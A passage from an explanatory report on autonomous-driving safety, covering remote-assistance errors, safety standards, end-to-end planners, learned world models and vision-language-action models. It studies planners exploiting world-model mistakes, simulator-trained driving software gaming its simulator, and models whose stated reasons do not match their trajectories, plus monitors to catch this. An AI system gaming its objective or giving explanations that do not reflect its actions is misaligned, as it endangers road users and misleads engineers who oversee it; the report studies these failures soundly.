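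Contracts work best for quantities whose error is bounded, such as a position in a lane. A failure to detect a cyclist is harder to describe this way. A contract could forbid missed detections altogether, but a single miss would break it, and it could offer no protection afterwards.

### What the car does after an alarm

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response. Stopping in the lane is safer if something may be directly ahead, though not always on a freeway. Pulling over clears the road, but the car must find a free path to the kerb, possibly using the same perception system that triggered the alarm. Pulling over can also be the wrong choice, as it was in the Cruise crash in San Francisco.

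The NTSB reports that a Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting a girl in Santa Monica in January 2026. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Stopping before pulling over seems safer after a collision, since a person can check for someone near the wheels before the car moves again.

Remote assistants can also answer questions about a scene, but too slowly for an emergency. In the pedestrian example, the car had 1.75 seconds to start braking, so a car can wait for an answer only if it is stationary or has plenty of room. An assistant may also be wrong, as one was about a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

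An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

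The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question. The account doesn't explain why the assistant got the answer wrong or how confident the car's own software was. But the planner apparently accepted the answer as a fact, much as planners accept a class label. Suppose the software had put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

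$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx16\%$$

That is far too high for the car to proceed when a child may be about to cross. The car could have waited or asked a second assistant. A second answer would help less if both assistants were given the same unclear image, because the image would be another common cause of error.

School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants. Better training and clearer images may reduce the assistants' wrong answers, but remote assistance can't catch a silent error, because the car contacts an assistant only when its software detects uncertainty.

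### What the standards ask of developers

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera with a failed image sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Possenti and colleagues place most hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and environmental problems such as fog under ISO 21448. Combined faults often involve both standards.

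Under ISO 21448, developers look for weaknesses in the system's design or performance and for the conditions that trigger them. In the lane example, the weakness is a lane detector that glare can mislead, and the triggering condition is low sun. The developer has to assess the resulting risk, improve the system or restrict where it operates, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This includes searching for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The Tempe crash clearly shows that design or performance weaknesses can cause harm even when nothing has broken.

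UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A developer who relies on two perception channels therefore has to justify the claim that they fail independently and deal with any causes that could make both fail together. Under the standard, companies should also keep measuring in service whether their assumptions hold. For a car with the lane contract above, a useful measure would be how often the camera and the map disagree by more than 0.5 metres.

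Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate or prescribes a particular monitor, so the quality of the argument matters a lot. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* says that measures taken before release are often not enough to certify systems that rely on machine learning, and describes runtime monitors as a promising addition.

*The missing link* (2021) shows what part of a safety case for perception could look like. It starts from a hazard, such as a left turn in front of an oncoming car, and works back to the perception errors that could cause it. Several misplaced detections in a row can make the system misjudge the oncoming car's speed, so the developer has to show that such runs are rare enough. Because detectors work on single frames, this requires a formula that links the error rate per frame to the rate of dangerous runs. As in the earlier example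 of the missed cyclist, the developer would greatly underestimate that rate by assuming that errors are independent from frame to frame.

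## End-to-end driving and learned world models

Many of the failures described so far became dangerous because perception left something the planner needed out of the object list. An end-to-end network has no hand-written list, and joint training, which adjusts all of the network's parts together, solves part of the interface problem but not all of it.

### What joint training changes

UniAD, a research system from 2023, was an influential early example. It has separate parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, but engineers train them together with planning as the final goal. The parts exchange learned features, which can carry more detail than object records.

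In a modular system, the detector learns only from labelled boxes. In joint training it also learns from the plan. The network minimises a combined loss such as

$$L=L_{plan}+\lambda L_{perc}$$

where $L_{plan}$ penalises a bad trajectory, $L_{perc}$ penalises bad boxes and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training changes the detector's weights $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces $L$. The part of that change that comes from planning is

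$$\frac{\partial L_{plan}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{plan}}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $a$ is the planned trajectory and $z$ is the set of features that perception passes to the planner. If a feature has no effect on the plan, the middle factor is zero and the planning loss doesn't correct errors in it. A wrong speed for a cyclist next to the car's path can produce a large correction, while the same error for a car in a side street produces almost none. Planner-based scores are meant to identify errors that affect the plan after training, whereas joint training corrects them during training.

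However, the planning loss depends on what happened in the training data. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb in 1,000 recordings and steps out in only one. In the other 999, the human driver drives on, so a network that never detects the pedestrian gets almost the same planning loss as one that does. This is a good reason to keep a perception loss as well.

A network can also detect a hazard and not act on it, as in the *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* tests described earlier. The car then hits the hazard. Engineers would call this an interface failure in a modular system, but a single network has no defined interface because nobody has specified what one layer should pass to the next.

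A wrong internal state is also harder to find afterwards. Investigators of the Tempe crash could read how Uber's software labelled the woman from moment to moment, but learned features have no readable labels. Engineers can train a second network to read objects out of these features, which shows that the information was there but not that the planner used it. Shen and colleagues describe policies that go directly from observations to actions as fast and compact, but with limited interpretability and safety guarantees.

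### Uncertainty inside an end-to-end planner

*SUPER-AD*, a camera-only system from November 2025, addresses a problem that joint training leaves in place. The paper argues that end-to-end planners treat what they perceive as fully reliable. As evidence, it reports high expected calibration errors and shows a planner leaving the road through an area that the network had confidently marked as drivable. The calibration errors measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but not how often that gap changes a plan.

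The system turns the camera images into an overhead map and estimates the class of each pixel. For each class it outputs a mean score and a standard deviation. It then draws several random sets of scores from these bell curves, converts each set into probabilities with the softmax function and averages them. Adding up the drivable classes gives $p$, the probability that the car can drive on that pixel. The safety score $S$ is

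$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5H$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. A pixel with a $p$ of 0.99 gets a safety score of 0.95, while one with a $p$ of 0.7 gets only 0.52. A planner based on an earlier system, DiffusionDrive, proposes several trajectories. Each one gets the lowest safety score along its path, which makes sense because a single unsafe spot can cause a crash. The planner discards any trajectory that crosses non-drivable pixels.

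The safety score $S$ depends only on $p$, so it can't detect a confident error. If the network gives a ditch a 99 per cent chance of being road, the ditch scores 0.95.

The system was tested on NAVSIM, the benchmark that replays recorded traffic. The table shows overall scores, out of 100, on a set of particularly hard and safety-critical scenes.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network and planner alone | 59.70 |
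| With the road map added | 66.55 |
| With the map's uncertainty added | 69.19 |
| Full system, which also encourages lane following | 69.74 |
| DiffusionDrive, with cameras and lidar | 66.24 |
| Human driver | 89.74 |

The map accounts for about 6.9 points of the improvement and its uncertainty for 2.6. Most of this gain came from staying on the road. Together, they raised the score for keeping to the drivable area from 73.4 to 84.6, but raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions only from 95.6 to 95.8.

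On the full set of test scenes, the system beat DiffusionDrive by just 0.3 points. On an older version of the metric, it scored 87.7, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 88.3 for the best system with lidar. These are good results for a system that uses only cameras, but a replay test is weak evidence of whether using uncertainty prevents crashes in closed-loop driving.

### How a learned world model chooses a plan

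A planner can also use a learned world model to compare the likely results of different actions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes one complete version of this process.

The software starts by compressing the current image from the front camera into a set of numbers. It then takes a candidate trajectory and generates 25 video frames showing what the camera would record if the car followed it. Nobody tells the model what other road users will do, so it has to predict their movements from the image. The software repeats this for every candidate and scores each imagined video:

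$$R=S\cdot\frac{w_T T+w_P P+w_C C}{w_T+w_P+w_C}$$

In this formula, $S$ is a safety term that falls when the video contains a collision and falls further if the collision comes early. $T$ measures how long the car keeps a safe clearance, $P$ is progress, $C$ is comfort and the $w$ terms are weights. All four measures run from 0 to 1. The car takes the trajectory with the highest score.

Suppose the weights are equal and a pedestrian is about to cross. Braking scores 1 for clearance, 0.2 for progress and 0.6 for comfort, so its total is 0.6. If the generated video shows no collision, continuing to drive scores 1 on all three, which is higher than braking. If the video shows an early collision, $S$ for continuing drops to near zero and braking scores higher.

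A world model can predict an overhead view of the scene instead of generating video. WoTE, which uses such predictions to evaluate trajectories, scored 67.27 on the hard NAVSIM scenes in *SUPER-AD*'s comparison, one point above DiffusionDrive.

### How prediction errors grow

Many world models predict a long future in short steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. This is called a *rollout*, and it lets small errors build up. Suppose a model works in half-second steps and misses a little of the braking of the car in front, so that its speed estimate gets worse by 0.1 m/s at every step. After $n$ steps the position error is

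$$0.5\times0.1\times(1+2+\dots+n)=0.025\,n(n+1)\text{ metres}$$

The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the position error if the speed errors are random and independent instead.

| Time ahead | Error always in the same direction | Independent random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | 0.27 m |
| 4 s | 1.8 m | 0.7 m |
| 8 s | 6.8 m | 1.9 m |

An error of 5 centimetres after one step can therefore become almost 7 metres after 16. The error may be even larger in real rollouts, because the model is less accurate when the predicted scene drifts away from anything in the training data. Waymo similarly says that its simulator's quality is harder to keep stable the longer a simulation runs, but it gives no error figures.

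*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes two ways a rollout can go wrong besides accumulated error. The model can encode the scene wrongly before it predicts anything, or it can ignore the action and generate a plausible future that would be the same whatever the car did. The paper's example of a physically impossible event is the ball in the game Pong teleporting back into play after a goal. Such events were most common in situations with little training data.

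Crashes are one such situation, since ordinary driving recordings almost never contain them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested how this affects predictions, using 100 dashcam recordings that each ended in a crash involving the recording car. Two published world models, Vista and GEM, received an image from half a second before the crash and the car's actual path. A third model had also trained on accident videos.

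| Imagined videos that contain a collision | Vista | GEM | Accident-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Uneventful dashcam recordings | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Half a second is too short for much error to accumulate, so Vista and GEM must have a more basic problem. Most often, the imagined car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. The planner would then get a video of braking instead of driving on. In other videos, the gap between the two vehicles stopped closing, or the whole scene froze. Together these problems appeared in nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In some of the rest, the other road user turned away or vanished. In one Vista video, a van disappeared just before it would have hit the car.

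The accident-trained model has an advantage in this test because it was trained on other videos from the same collection. It also predicted collisions in 4 of 50 uneventful clips (8 per cent), so its true false-alarm rate on such footage could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent. If a car checked one future per second, a rate of 8 per cent would mean a false alarm about every 12 seconds. On ordinary driving data from nuScenes, the rate was at most 1 per cent for all three models, which could still mean a false alarm every couple of minutes.

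### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

A planner that picks the predicted future that scores best tends to pick one in which its world model has failed to predict a danger. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, a form of the optimizer's curse.

The accident-trained model missed 14 per cent of the crashes. Suppose a planner considers braking and ten trajectories that would all end in a collision, and the model misses each collision independently with that probability. The chance that at least one dangerous trajectory looks safe is

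$$1-0.86^{10}\approx78\%$$

The planner would choose a crash about four times in five, because a trajectory that looks safe and makes more progress scores higher than braking. But the ten trajectories start from the same image, so the model's errors would be strongly correlated and the real figure would be much lower. If the model always missed either all ten collisions or none, the figure would stay at 14 per cent. Considering more trajectories never reduces the risk of choosing a crash and can greatly increase it.

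The survivorship-bias researchers also tested how their accident-trained model and Vista affect the choice of a trajectory. A human drove a research van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path on a cart. Afterwards, the software chose between driving on and braking at 30 moments before the dummy started crossing and 30 moments during the crossing. With Vista, it chose correctly every time before the crossing but chose to brake at only nine of the 30 moments during it. In at least one case, Vista predicted that the dummy would stay at a constant distance while the van drove towards it. With the accident-trained model, the software always chose to brake during the crossing, but it also chose to brake too early at three of the moments before it.

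This is direct evidence that an optimistic world model can lead to dangerous choices, though the 60 moments come from only six trials and the software never controlled the van. A larger test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners disagreed and only one had a successful trajectory. Using Vista to choose between the two trajectories gave a score of 0.637, and using the accident-trained model gave 0.783. Always choosing the better trajectory would have given 0.959, well above both.

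*DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a driving system trained to predict future images, shows a similar failure at a busy junction. Its world model didn't predict the oncoming vehicles that were about to appear, and the planner turned left when it shouldn't have.

Developers can limit how much a planner exploits errors in its world model by keeping candidate plans close to trajectories that people have driven, or by using an ensemble of world models and penalising futures on which they disagree. But if all the models learned from recordings without crashes, they could all wrongly predict a safe outcome.

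### Training and testing in generated scenes

Outside the car, world models can generate training data for a planner and simulate traffic to test it. A mistake in either use doesn't endanger anyone immediately, so developers have time to find it. But if they miss it, it can affect every car that receives the software.

*GAIA-2* (2025), from Wayve, presents synthetic data generation as one use of generative world models. Waymo says an automated critic finds poor driving in its recordings, and the company then generates better alternatives for training. Waymo also trains its driving software by trial and error in simulation. This training searches for high-scoring behaviour, so it can exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated pedestrians tend to vanish just before a collision, driving at them has no penalty. The software could learn a dangerous habit and still do well in every test that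 uses the same simulator.

Engineers want to control what happens in a test scene. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates matching videos for several cameras and lets engineers set the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the model's successor, GAIA-3, can also turn a scene into a safety-critical one and re-create it for cars with different camera positions. NVIDIA has released OmniDreams, which runs in real time so driving software can steer through the generated scene. NVIDIA suggests the model could also serve as the core of a driving system.

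Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change a recorded drive with a text prompt, add road users to it or send the car down another route. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings struggle with new routes because they have no images of places the original car never passed. Waymo's model can generate the missing parts, and it can also generate unusual events, such as an encounter with an elephant, complete with lidar data. But nobody can compare an invented event with a recording, and Waymo publishes no measurements of how realistic these scenes are.

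A simulation can look convincing and still have the wrong physics. *WorldLens* (2025) rated six research models for physical plausibility on a scale that goes up to 10, and all six averaged between 2.3 and 2.6. None of the six comes from the companies above, whose models may be much better. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows vehicles changing shape in images that a rival system generated to predict the scene only half a second later, though its researchers picked these examples to show their own model's advantages.

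Control over generated video can also be imprecise. In the survivorship-bias study, vehicles in the generated video moved about 96 per cent as far to the side as specified, and pedestrians about 84 per cent. If a test is meant to put a pedestrian just inside the car's path, such an error could leave the pedestrian just outside it, and the planner would pass without having to avoid the pedestrian.

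The most important requirement for a simulator used in testing is that planners that fail on the road also fail in the simulator. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies of GAIA-3 show that simulated tests closely match real driving results, and that the model cut the rate of rejected synthetic tests fivefold. Comparing simulated and real results is the right measurement, but a close match in ordinary traffic could hide a poor match in near-crashes. Vista and GEM would also look reliable if tested only on uneventful drives.

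Waymo says its driving software, its simulator and the critic that judges the driving all derive from one foundation model. Improving that model helps all three, but sharing it adds the risk that they have related errors. If the model represents closed freeway lanes poorly, for example, the simulator may generate them badly and the critic may fail to flag a car that enters one. Waymo adapts the model separately for each task and keeps explicit objects in its simulations, both of which should reduce this risk. It doesn't say how it tests for shared errors.

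### When the stated reason doesn't match the plan

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. It might write that it will slow down for a pedestrian, then output a trajectory that does so. If the text is accurate, it gives engineers a readable account of the car's internal state, which most end-to-end systems don't provide. But the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that an explanation didn't necessarily cause the trajectory that follows it.

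In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by comparing the direction named in each model's text with the side on which its trajectory ended. One of them, ORION, named a direction too rarely to be judged.

| Model | Scenes where the text named a direction | Trajectory ended on that side |
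|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may underrate them. Their explanations include small movements, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. On a road that bends left, a car could nudge right and still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, so its text probably referred more often to full turns, which are easier to score.

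In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the text before the model produced its trajectory, for example by replacing "left" with "right". They measured how far the trajectory moved compared with a harmless rewording. For Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the decision moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at its end. They consider this effect weak because blanking the cameras moved the trajectory five times as far on average. But 2.1 metres is more than half the width of a lane, so the text seems to influence this model.

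AutoVLA showed the opposite pattern. On the scenes in the table, reversing the decision in its text moved its trajectory by only 0.2 metres on average, less than half as far as deleting the text did. Its plan barely depends on what the text says, although the two usually match. They may match because both follow from the same images and driving instructions. An engineer who checked only whether they matched would therefore trust the explanation too much.

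Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object named as the reason in the model's explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectories didn't always change with them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but the trajectory stayed about the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand which objects affect the car. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian at the crosswalk and a parked vehicle. The car proceeds because of the light, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of such questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that gave better answers didn't produce more accurate trajectories when the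 scene changed. Good answers don't guarantee good driving, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two.

Training can improve the match between a model's explanation and its planned trajectory. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), several systems are rewarded for this match during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that models trained for the most accurate trajectories were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit their actions. Training for consistent explanations improved the fit but made the trajectories about 5 per cent less accurate. That loss may be acceptable, although another AI model judged the consistency and could have made mistakes.

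*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a runtime monitor that compares the car's explanation with its trajectory. Such a monitor could catch a car that announces a stop and then accelerates. It would miss an error that affects both, such as leaving a pedestrian out of the explanation and the plan.

### The dispute over structured outputs

Waymo has moved towards a few large models. It says its early system, with separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, became impossible to maintain at scale. Developers disagree mostly about whether a system also needs to represent objects explicitly and check the plan separately.

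Supporters of a single network argue that it adapts better because it doesn't rely on rules written for particular places. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says Wayve's system has driven in more than 500 cities without being tuned for them, after training on data from over 70 countries. That would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised local roads. But the number of cities doesn't measure how often the system makes dangerous mistakes, and an investor has an interest in presenting the company well.

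Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standards at the scale at which it operates. He compared the risk to that of chatbots, saying that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and that a car can't take back an action. Waymo has driven over 200 million miles without a human driver, so its judgement deserves weight. Axios notes that it also has a commercial interest in strict safety standards, which would favour the company with the longest record. Waymo hasn't published the results of its end-to-end tests, so outsiders can't check whether the systems it rejected were as good as its competitors' current ones.

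The separate validation layer is probably the strongest part of Waymo's case. Waymo says it compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break them or risk a collision. This can stop a bad plan even if nobody can explain why the network proposed it. It could also limit model exploitation, because each plan would have to pass a second evaluation that works differently from the first.

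How well the validation layer protects against a wrong world representation depends on where it gets its information. In Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the main model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals and the model has missed a cyclist, the layer may approve a path that hits the cyclist. A check with its own access to the sensor data, like the simple lidar channel in the previous section, would have a better chance of stopping the car. Waymo calls its layer independent but doesn't say whether it has such access.
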